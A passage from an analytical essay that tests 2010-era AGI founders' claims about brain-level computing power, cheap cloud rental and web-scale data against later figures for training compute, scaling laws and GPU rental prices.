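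Hardware is still improving, but AI companies are buying up the best chips, so the November Top500 list had just 27 new machines, the fewest in its history. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the two largest known AI data centers, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, have combined computing power equal to that of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s on the 16-bit numbers common in AI work. The larger site must have at least half the total, so its peak speed is at least 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times Legg's figure and more than three years before his predicted date.

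That figure is a theoretical peak at low precision, so it doesn't belong on Legg's graph, though it is more relevant to AI. Legg expected a steady trend in government supercomputers, but that trend slowed while private companies built much larger machines for neural networks.

Legg also mentioned in 2009 that a desktop computer with two high-end graphics cards could perform about 10^13 FLOP/s when multiplying matrices, the main operation in a neural network. He had read that less powerful cards could train certain deep networks about 100 times as fast as an ordinary processor. People could already buy this hardware, and it turned out to matter more for AI over the next few years than the supercomputers did.

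### How much computing power a brain needs

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina fairly well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes about 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

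The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume, is doubtful. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neuron count would give 10^12. He did scale by neuron count in an earlier estimate, and got 10^13. Both ways of measuring size are reasonable, but we can't tell from either whether the rest of the brain works anything like a retina.

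In his best-known calculation, from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he also scaled up from computer models of small parts of the brain, such as the regions that locate sounds. These gave lower figures, around 10^14 or 10^15, and he settled on 10^16 to be conservative.

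The most careful estimate came later. Carlsmith, a philosopher working for Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- The mechanistic method asks how much computing it would take to model the brain's parts in enough detail to do what it does. The brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. If each handles between 0.1 and 1 signals per second, and each signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP to model, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
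- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work existing programs can approximate and scales up, as Moravec did. Carlsmith gave this less weight, partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex, one of the parts in question, is doing.
- The limit method uses physics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A brain running on about 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, which suggests a ceiling on how much computing it can be doing.
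- The communication method works from how much information the brain can move around. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly and had not checked the estimates.

He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that the task required more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10 percent. He warned that the science was far from settled, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates.

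| Estimate | Operations per second | Year the fastest listed machine reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 2002 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 2005 |
| Carlsmith, central | 10^15 | 2008 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 2013 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 2018 |

(Moravec counted computer instructions and Kurzweil counted calculations, but the difference from FLOP is small beside the uncertainty in the estimates.)

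The highest of these estimates is 10,000 times the lowest, but the fastest machines went from the lowest to the highest in sixteen years. At that rate, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power would shift the date of sufficient hardware by only about four years. This is a strength of the argument, because exponential growth makes the exact requirement less important. By most of these estimates, the fastest machines were already fast enough when the founders were raising money.

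Peter Voss didn't intend to copy the brain, so he thought Kurzweil's figure was far too high. An estimate of the computing needed to reproduce the brain's processing is a poor guide to what a machine that works differently would need. Carlsmith agrees that the most efficient way of doing a task need not resemble the brain's. But this doesn't show that a particular alternative needs less computing. We know that the brain's processing is enough for human-level intelligence because the brain already works. Nobody could say how much computing Voss's design needed to reach that level until somebody got it to work.

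Ben Goertzel and J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who wrote about AI and nanotechnology, also thought that sufficient hardware already existed. *Early retirement*, a Foresight Institute blog post from about this time, takes Moravec's 10^14 as an upper bound and offers a guess of between 10^13 and 10^14 for the true requirement, which a buyer could already get for somewhere between the price of a car and the price of a house. It gives three reasons for the lower figure: the retina is probably very efficient for its size, much of the brain is just wiring, and the retina doesn't learn. The last seems to be a reason for a higher estimate, since a part of the brain that learns should need more computing than one that doesn't.

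The post also considers what would happen if the hardware came first. If progress in AI depends on faster computers, AI should improve gradually as they do. But if computers are already fast enough and only the algorithm is missing, human-level AI could appear suddenly when somebody finds it. A founder who thought the hardware was already good enough therefore had less reason to trust any date based on a graph of computer speeds. In a passage the writer quotes, Kurzweil made separate predictions for hardware and software. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020 but thought it would take until 2029 to master most of the software.

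All of these estimates also leave out memory and the speed at which a computer can move data. Carlsmith gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, a neuroscientist who ran a large brain simulation. He didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strength of every synapse, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at each step.

### Running a mind and training one

Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain cover only running a mind whose software already exists. With neural networks, developers get the software by training, which takes far more computing than running the trained network. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a 2015 image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself,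 which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years.

The founders said little about this distinction, although Moravec had described it in 1998. He expected manufacturers to train robots' software on central computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in each robot, and then copy the results. Suppose a robot uses a system the size of ResNet-152 to classify one picture per second, which takes 10^10 FLOP/s. A central computer 1,000 times as fast would run at 10^13 FLOP/s, the speed Legg gave for a desktop computer with two graphics cards, and could finish the training in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. So a small company in 2010 was roughly right to think it could afford the hardware for a vision system.

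A human mind is a much bigger job. Take Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, and suppose that a machine learns as a person does, by running for 30 years. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so the total is

10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

A petaflop machine, about as fast as the world's best in 2008, would take the full 30 years. An exaflop machine (10^18 FLOP/s) would take about 12 days. On this estimate, a founder in 2010 could have had a machine fast enough to run a mind but too slow to train one within the ten years he was promising investors. To train one in that time, he would have needed at least three petaflop machines working full time on a single attempt.

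Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the program learns as much from each operation as a child does, that the designers can build in whatever evolution has already put into a newborn's brain, and that their first attempt works. If they needed a hundred full-length attempts, the total would be 10^26 operations.

The Foresight Institute's writer thought that programmers could already make a machine do most of what people do, given enough effort, but that making one that could learn new concepts for itself was much harder. He suspected that this sort of learning needed the brain's "extravagant computing resources". He came close to seeing the problem, but he was still discussing how fast the machine would have to be, not how long it would have to run.

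### What training has actually taken

This arithmetic can now be compared with published estimates for real systems. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The developers of GPT-4 and Grok 4 didn't publish their training compute, so those entries could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at 10^15 FLOP/s |
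|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 8 minutes |
| GPT-3 (language) | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 10 years |
| GPT-4 (language) | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 670 years |
| Grok 4 (language) | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 16,000 years |

Three people at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the network that persuaded many researchers to take deep learning seriously, on two graphics cards in less than a week. Thirteen years later, training Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, took about a billion times as much computing. Over the same period, the speed of the fastest listed supercomputer grew about a hundredfold. The rest of the increase came mainly from companies buying far more chips, running them for months and switching to less precise arithmetic. No one could have predicted this from a graph like Legg's, because it depended on how much money people were willing to spend.

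Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the 10^24 FLOP that Carlsmith's central figure implies for the imaginary human upbringing, but the model fell well short of an adult's general ability. A lifetime's worth of computing by that estimate was therefore not enough with the algorithms of 2023. The top of Carlsmith's range implies 10^26 FLOP for a lifetime. Grok 4 was trained with at least that much, unlike GPT-4.

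Training a model can take far more computation than running it, as GPT-3 shows. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers and performs about two operations with each of them for every word or part of a word it produces, or about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. Legg's desktop computer could in principle have done that 28 times a second, which is faster than most people read, but it would have needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, and graphics cards of the time had a few at most. Training GPT-3 on the same desktop would have taken about a thousand years. Jaguar, the fastest listed computer in the world at the time, would have needed almost six years, even at full capacity.

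### Whether hardware stopped mattering

Legg's claim that computing power was no longer the issue suggests a threshold. Below it AGI is impossible, and above it everything depends on the algorithm. The record of language models looks different. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many networks of different sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next piece of a text. This error, called the loss, fell smoothly as training compute increased, over a range of more than a millionfold. They found that it was roughly proportional to

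C^(−0.05)

where C is the training compute, provided that the developer also chose a suitable size of network. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so each tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11 percent. The gain is modest, but it is reliable enough to plan around. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's loss in advance from trial runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

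This counts against Legg's version of the argument and partly supports Moravec's. In these experiments, computing power never stopped being a constraint. But a formula for loss does not forecast AGI, because nobody knows what loss corresponds to human-level ability, or whether any does.

Legg could reasonably reply that the formula describes a particular kind of network, the transformer, which researchers at Google had to invent first, in 2017. To that extent, the main question was indeed about algorithms. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute than in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic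 Progress in Language Models*, estimated a halving time of about 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would mean a halving time of 6 months.

Over ten years, halving the computing requirement every 16 months reduces it by a factor of about 180, while halving it every 8 months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000. At the faster rate, a result that took 10^25 FLOP at the start of the decade would take about 3 × 10^20 at the end, which a desktop running at 10^13 FLOP/s could complete in about a year. If progress like that continued for long enough, a small company could meet almost any training requirement, and the founders would have been wrong only about the timing.

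Better algorithms may not have been enough to rescue a small company in 2010. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the improvements made since 2012 and found that most of them saved little compute. Most of the gain they could account for came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, whose advantage is slight at small scale and grows with the amount of compute. A founder who had invented the transformer in 2010 and tried it on two graphics cards might well have concluded that it was not much better than existing networks.

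## The argument from cheap cloud computing

The founders' second argument was that a small team could now use machines that only large institutions had been able to own. From November 2010, a founder who wanted to try a new kind of network on more than two graphics cards could rent them from Amazon by the hour instead of buying them. Renting a hundred for a weekend cost about $5,000.

This argument is separate from the one about computing power, because a fast computer may not be available to most developers. Jaguar, the fastest listed machine in 2009, belonged to an American national laboratory and was no help to a start-up. If anyone can rent computing power, more teams can try to build AGI, and each can test an idea within days of having it.

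Ben Goertzel, whose team used Amazon's cloud, said in 2013 that it had become cheaper and easier to use since 2009, but that software was still the main limit on his work. Itamar Arel thought a modest cluster of computers would be enough for a rudimentary AGI. Scott Phoenix of Vicarious, which had by then raised about $70 million, went furthest. He put the price of storage, memory and computing power at "near zero", according to IDG News Service's *The 'summer of AI' is here, this startup chief says*.

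### Renting by the hour

*Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009), a Berkeley paper that gave the standard account of the economics, explained why renting computers had become attractive. Amazon charged 10 cents an hour for a basic machine, and a customer could add another in two to five minutes. Renting a thousand machines for one hour therefore cost $100, the same as renting one machine for a thousand hours, but the results came in an hour instead of six weeks.

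Their example was Peter Harkins, an engineer at the *Washington Post*, who used 200 of Amazon's machines to convert 17,481 pages of Hillary Clinton's travel documents for the web. He finished within nine hours of their release. The job took 1,407 machine-hours, or two months on a single machine, and would have cost $141 at 10 cents an hour.

This approach works only to the extent that a program can split its work across many machines. Harkins could convert each page separately, but training a neural network is harder to divide because the machines have to keep exchanging updates to the network's weights.

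Renting also suits some customers better than others. Suppose a company keeps its own servers busy for a fraction u of the time. Renting is then cheaper if

rental price per hour < cost of owning per hour ÷ u

Armbrust and colleagues imagine a service that needs 500 servers at noon but only 300 on average. Its ratio of average to peak use, u, is 0.6, so renting saves money as long as it costs less than 1.7 times as much per hour as owning. Estimates for real data centers put u between 5 and 20 percent, so renting would break even at five or more times the hourly cost of owning. A small AI team that runs an experiment and then spends a week studying the result has a low u, so it should rent. A company that trains networks around the clock has a u close to 1 and gains much less from renting.

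The low prices that small teams paid depended on a few very large companies having machines to spare. Armbrust and colleagues cite estimates that the owner of a data center with tens of thousands of computers paid between a fifth and a seventh of what the owner of a medium-sized one paid for hardware, network capacity and power. Building such a large data center was "a hundred-million-dollar undertaking", and they thought the business might end up with a handful of providers.

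### What $3 million bought in 2010

Amazon (2010) advertised its first graphics-card machines as needing no upfront investment or long-term commitment. Its cloud division, AWS, charged $2.10 an hour for them (*New EC2 Instance Type*). Each had two Nvidia M2050 processors, and one processor could perform up to 515 billion operations a second on 64-bit numbers. The blogger fujohnwang (2010) gave a speed of about 10^12 operations a second per processor for the shorter numbers used in neural networks (*Amazon offers cluster GPU instances*), so a machine could reach about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s on them.

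Suppose Goertzel had spent the whole $3 million a year he wanted on these machines and paid no salaries:

$3,000,000 ÷ $2.10 ≈ 1.43 × 10^6 machine-hours

1.43 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 10^22 FLOP

That is about 1/30 of what it took to train GPT-3 and 1/2,000 of what it took to train GPT-4, going by the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Even Arel's $10 million would have bought only 1/9 of the compute needed for GPT-3.

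The real shortfall would have been larger, since programs rarely keep a processor at its peak speed. Each M2050 also had only 3 gigabytes of memory. Storing GPT-3's 350 gigabytes would have taken 59 machines, and training needs several times as much memory as storage. The machines exchanged data at 10 gigabits a second, so sending one copy of GPT-3 would have taken nearly five minutes. Amazon also limited new customers to eight machines unless they asked for more, and spending $3 million at that limit would have taken 20 years.

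Smaller clusters worked well enough. Exposito, Taboada and colleagues tested Amazon's machines with up to 64 graphics processors and judged them a viable option for scientific computing. A cluster of that size is a reasonable guess at what Arel meant by "modest". It cost $67 an hour and had a peak speed of 6.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, almost two-thirds of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. So Arel's claim was plausible for running an existing rudimentary AGI, but it looks much weaker for training one. In a full year at peak speed, the cluster would have performed about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

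But the neural networks of the time needed far less computing than GPT-3. Training AlexNet, the landmark network of 2012, would have cost about $150 on Amazon's machines at peak speed, or less than $450 at a third of that speed. At the lower price, Goertzel's $3 million would have paid for it 20,000 times over. Rented computing was abundant for the neural networks that existed, and a founder had little reason to expect that to change.

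Cloud hardware then improved slowly. According to TOP500 (2016), Amazon did not introduce another machine for general computing on graphics processors until 2016. The machine it added in between was mainly for graphics. During the first years of the deep learning boom, researchers who wanted the latest chips often had to buy their own.

### The same sum in 2026

The cost of renting an H100, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, depends on the seller. In mid-October, completed rentals cost $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). By late November the price was $2.95 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). Amazon charged more for reserved chips, at $5.19 an hour in most of its American regions (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*).

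At $2.95 per hour for each chip, $3 million rents about a million chip-hours, or 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At Amazon's price, it buys 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The same money thus buys 200 to 360 times as much computing as it did in 2010, although some of the gain comes from less precise arithmetic.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Rental cost at 2010 price | Rental cost at $2.95 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
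| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 | $150 | 41 cents |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | $88 million | $250,000 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | $5.8 billion | $16 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | $150 billion | $410 million |

These costs are all for hardware running at peak speed, so a real bill might be two or three times as high. Even then, a company with $3 million could now train GPT-3 several times, and it would be closer to affording GPT-4 than the founders were to affording GPT-3.

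However, $3 million would pay for less than 1 percent of Grok 4's training, even with the hardware running at peak speed. Phoenix was nearly right about the price of a single operation, but between AlexNet and Grok 4, the number of operations in a leading training run rose by a factor of a billion, while the price of a rented operation fell by a factor of only a few hundred.

### Why the largest firms pulled ahead

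Cheap cloud computing helps a rich company as much as a poor one. If renting a thousand machines costs a thousand times as much as renting one, whoever has the most money can still run the biggest experiment. This advantage mattered little while researchers were limited mainly by ideas, as Goertzel thought he was, but it became important once they found that larger training runs reliably gave better results.

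DeepMind's founders came to want more computing than they could easily pay for. Amazon had been renting out graphics processors for more than three years when they sold the company to Google in 2014. Demis Hassabis later explained that Google's computers would speed up the research and that he had been spending too much of his time raising money. The sale also made the founders rich, which is a reason to doubt his explanation, but the company's later work gives it some support. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, using 5,000 of Google's own first-generation AI chips to generate practice games. Google did not rent those chips to outside customers, so an independent DeepMind could not have used them.

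Training Grok 4 in three months would take about 190,000 H100s, with each chip working at a third of its peak speed. No one can rent that many for just a few hours. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, Elon Musk said in October 2026 that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy graphics processors and expand its AI data centers. That is 4,000 times what Arel thought human-level AGI would cost.

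Some of the leading developers do rent computing power. *AI算力市場變天？*, from the Taiwanese news site NOWnews, reports that SpaceX supplies computing to Anthropic and Google, and that they can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial commitment. But these are negotiated contracts between very large companies, unlike the credit-card accounts that Amazon offered in 2006.

Smaller customers have lost some of the flexibility that made the cloud attractive. Armbrust and colleagues thought earlier computing services had failed because of shortcomings like those of Intel's, which in 2000 and 2001 required a contract and did not rent by the hour. In 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 percent and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that customers had already booked all the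 capacity due to come online before August or September. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes start-ups competing with much larger companies for chips, and new brokers that find short-term contracts for these start-ups.

Prices have also stopped falling steadily. In June 2025 Amazon cut the price of its H100 machines by up to 45 percent (AWS, *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances*, 2025). A year later it raised the price of reserved chips by about 20 percent, its second increase of 2026, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). In October, Asianet Newsable reported figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January and rents for the newer B200 had risen 120 percent.

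The shortage may not last. By late November some suppliers were offering discounts, and an executive at one AI service company told The Information that multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks, NOWnews reports. But a 40 percent cut would reduce the table's figure for Grok 4 only from $410 million to about $250 million. Ordinary changes in rental prices are too small to make the largest training runs affordable for a start-up.

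### Cheaper models from smaller laboratories

The best evidence for the founders comes from companies that have built capable models for much less. In late 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory funded by a hedge fund, estimated that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. Like the sums above, this estimate multiplies chip-hours by rent, in this case 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each. The total is little more than half of Arel's budget, but it leaves out the earlier research and failed experiments, which a founder starting from nothing would also have had to pay for.

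DeepSeek could also learn from a decade of other people's work. By 2024 researchers knew that large transformers worked and roughly how to train them. The founders were proposing to get there first, which meant funding work on many ideas that would turn out to be wrong.

Capable models have also become cheap to use. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* gives DeepSeek's off-peak price for its V4.1 Flash model as 60 cents per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $20. *AI* (2026), in the Greek business publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, attributes a general fall in token prices partly to cheaper open models and partly to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. It quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, as saying that businesses can get a lot of work done with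 a fairly cheap model. Small companies can therefore build on models they could not have afforded to train.

Renting hardware to run such a model can cost more than paying its developer for the same work, however. The call-center consultancy in the Tom's Hardware report rented a server with four H200 chips for $18.37 an hour, or $441 a day, to run V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek would have charged between $184 and $223 a day for the same work. Each request to a coding model resends most of the earlier conversation, so the server spent most of its time reprocessing old text. The consultancy went back to Claude, which cost it about $5,500 a month through flat-rate subscriptions.

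## The argument from the volume of data

Cheap computing is of little use to a learning program that has too few examples. The founders' third argument was that this shortage had ended. Learning programs make fewer mistakes as they see more examples, and the internet was full of text, pictures and video that anyone could copy at almost no cost. So the methods that had disappointed researchers in the 1980s and 1990s might have been sound and only lacked data.

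By 2010, researchers at Microsoft and Google had produced good experimental evidence that more examples help. They were trying to improve narrow products and made no forecasts about AGI.

### A billion words, then a trillion

Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft wanted a better grammar checker. Instead of first designing new algorithms, they tried giving existing ones far more text. The task was to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". For *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times as much as anyone had used for the problem before. They trained four learning programs on larger and larger portions of this text and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street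 Journal*.

The programs were still improving at a billion words. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the text grew tenfold. Going from a million words to a billion raised accuracy on "then" and "than" from 96.2 to 98.8 percent, which removed two-thirds of the errors, and on "among" and "between" from 81.8 to 90.2 percent. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how much they spent on algorithms and how much on collecting text.

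Their task had an unusual advantage, though, because well-edited text already contains the right answers. A program can hide a word, guess it and check the guess against the original. Most language tasks need people to supply the answers. To learn grammar from worked examples, a program needs people to mark the structure of every sentence, and Banko and Brill did not expect anyone to do that for a billion words soon. Even for simple counting, a billion words is sometimes too few. An early reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that estimates of word frequency stabilized for many words but not all.

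Eight years later, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), turned the finding into general advice in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They compared a million-word collection that one of them had used as a student with a trillion-word collection that Google released in 2006 as counts of word sequences. The newer text came straight from the web and was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but they thought its size more than made up for that. In their view, speech recognition and machine translation had succeeded because people transcribe and translate every day for their own reasons and leave behind huge numbers of worked examples.

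They also described a program that repairs photographs. When someone deletes an unwanted car or person from a picture, the program fills the hole with a patch from another photograph. The results were poor when the program had thousands of photographs to choose from, but the same algorithm did quite well with millions.

Halevy and colleagues did not think data was enough by itself. A trillion words could be the basis of a complete model for some tasks, they wrote, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data". To predict a date for AGI from their paper, someone would also have needed to know when researchers would learn how to do this. Halevy and colleagues advised researchers to rely on counts of actual words and phrases, and warned that abstract features with no counterpart in language are hard to learn. Part of this advice is now outdated, because the language models that later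 made the best use of web text are neural networks, which learn such abstract features.

### An argument the founders seldom made

The founders talked less about data than about hardware or money. The clearest statement comes from Scott Phoenix of Vicarious, who told IDG News Service that a "summer of AI" was beginning and cited the availability of "lots and lots of data" as one of the signs.

But Phoenix said this several years after the other founders had made their forecasts. The interview is undated, but it mentions a news story from the previous week about a British grandmother who typed "please" and "thank you" into her Google searches. MPR News' *Google charmed by grandma's polite searches* (2016) appeared on 17 June, so he was probably speaking later that month. By then deep learning had already had its first big successes with large datasets, so he was partly describing what had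 happened.

In a 2015 interview, the World Economic Forum's *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter*, he had named different requirements for the next revolution in AI. The first was processing power, and the harder one was an understanding of the neocortex, the part of the brain that lets people learn and reason. He did not mention the amount of data. Vicarious also claimed that its methods needed "orders of magnitude" less training than conventional ones. If that was true, the company had less to gain than its competitors from a large number of examples.

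Jeff Hawkins of Numenta came close to arguing the opposite. In late 2012 his company was preparing to sell Grok, a service that takes live data from thermostats, machines or web clicks and predicts what comes next. In a profile on the news site MacSurfer, he said that looking at old data makes sense only "if you think the world doesn't change", and he expected much of the technology for storing and searching it to be a relic within a few years. He complained to VentureBeat that people were storing a lot of data without working out how to use it. Hawkins accepted that a learner needs examples, since Grok's predictions improved as it received more data, but he thought it should learn from a continuous stream and keep very little, as he believed the brain does. This turned out to be wrong for language, because developers have trained the leading models on enormous stores of old text.

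Ben Goertzel wanted his system to learn mainly from a robot's own experience, as a toddler does, so web text was not central to his plan either. Itamar Arel's forecast was conditional on funding, and Shane Legg's main question was about algorithms. The argument from the volume of data seems to have influenced the founders' predicted dates less than their other arguments did, although it had the best published evidence.

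### Labels, raw text and practice

"Data" can mean several things, and some take much more work to obtain than others. A labeled example includes the right answer, which someone usually had to supply. Raw text and images come without labels. A program gains experience by acting and observing the results, so this kind of data doesn't exist until the program acts.

Labels mattered most in 2012. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that came almost free from the web, but researchers had to pay people online to label them by what they show. Its yearly contest gave entrants about 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. MIT Technology Review's *Ilya Sutskever, 29* profiles one of the three people at Toronto who won the 2012 contest with a network called AlexNet. AlexNet's top five guesses missed the correct label for about 15 percent of the test photographs, compared with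 26 percent for the next best entry.

AlexNet's basic techniques dated from the 1980s, which supports the idea that old methods had been short of data. They had also been short of computing power, so a researcher in 1995 could have done little with a million large photographs. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Emerj that from about 2009 graphics processors let researchers train models 10 to 20 times bigger. He recalled that a typical image in 1990s data sets was 32 by 32 pixels, while programs now worked with 256 by 256, or 64 times as many pixels.

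OpenAI's GPT models, which began in 2018, learned from raw text. Such a model predicts the next token in a passage and compares its prediction with the actual one. Banko and Brill had obtained labels in much the same way, without manual labelling, but only for a few pairs of easily confused words, whereas for GPT every word in the text serves as a label. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens that nobody had prepared for the purpose. This development best fits the argument from data, and it came roughly a decade after the founders' forecasts.

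Since about 2024, reinforcement learning, the method DeepMind favoured from the start, has become an important further step in training language models. A model attempts many mathematical problems or programming tasks, another program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The internet can supply the problems, but the developer has to pay for the computing that produces each attempt.

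A program can practice extensively by trial and error only where its mistakes do little harm. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had founded an AI company, made this point about DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* (Marcus 2016). The program had only eighteen joystick actions to choose from and could play as many games as it needed without serious consequences. A household robot has far more choices and can't learn by trial and error on that scale, because even one mistake, such as putting the cat in the dishwasher, would be unacceptable to its owner. Goertzel faced the same difficulty, because a physical robot gathers experience no faster than real time.

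### How much text a budget can use

A developer with a fixed amount of computing has to decide how to divide it. A bigger network can represent more, but each token costs more to process, so the network sees less text. If N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens it trains on, then

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The network performs about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust itself.

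To find the best division, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks at DeepMind. They described the loss (the prediction error) with the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text completely. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. The third term expresses the argument from data mathematically, because if D is fixed, the loss can never fall below E + B/D^β, however large the network becomes.

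In practice α and β are about equal. The best ratio of text to network size is then

D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

which is the same for every budget. With α at 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the values that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives as an illustration, the ratio comes to 20. This is the usual rule of thumb, 20 tokens for each parameter.

Earlier models were far from it. Kaplan's 2020 scaling laws suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the network 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers therefore built larger and larger networks and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

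| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 1,900 |

DeepMind used the same amount of compute to train Gopher and Chinchilla, but Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6 percent on a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. Competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year later. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that the larger training set might have contained some answers to their language-prediction tests, but they thought this less likely for the exam questions.

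The rule also shows what a founder could have done with the web in 2010. If D is 20N, training compute is 120N². The $3 million a year that Goertzel wanted would have rented about 10^22 FLOP, so

N = √(10^22 ÷ 120) ≈ 9 × 10^9

D = 20N ≈ 1.8 × 10^11

That is enough to train a network of about 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. In 2001, Banko and Brill had already estimated that there were hundreds of billions of words of text online. A founder who spent the whole sum on computing would therefore have run out of compute before he ran out of text, and the growth of the web since 2001 would have made little difference to him. At the same ratio of parameters to tokens, compute rises with the square of the amount of text. Training on a trillion tokens would have taken 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or thirty years of Goertzel's budget.

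The figure of 20 is not exact. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found it nearly optimal on a different collection of text, but a replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), cites work in which a lower ratio was best for high-quality text. The rule also ignores the cost of running the finished model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends because it is cheaper to use, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B. At Llama 3 8B's ratio, 10^22 FLOP would have trained a network of about 900 million parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. So a founder could have used more of the web, but he would have ended up with a weaker model than the same compute could have produced.

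### Children learn from much less

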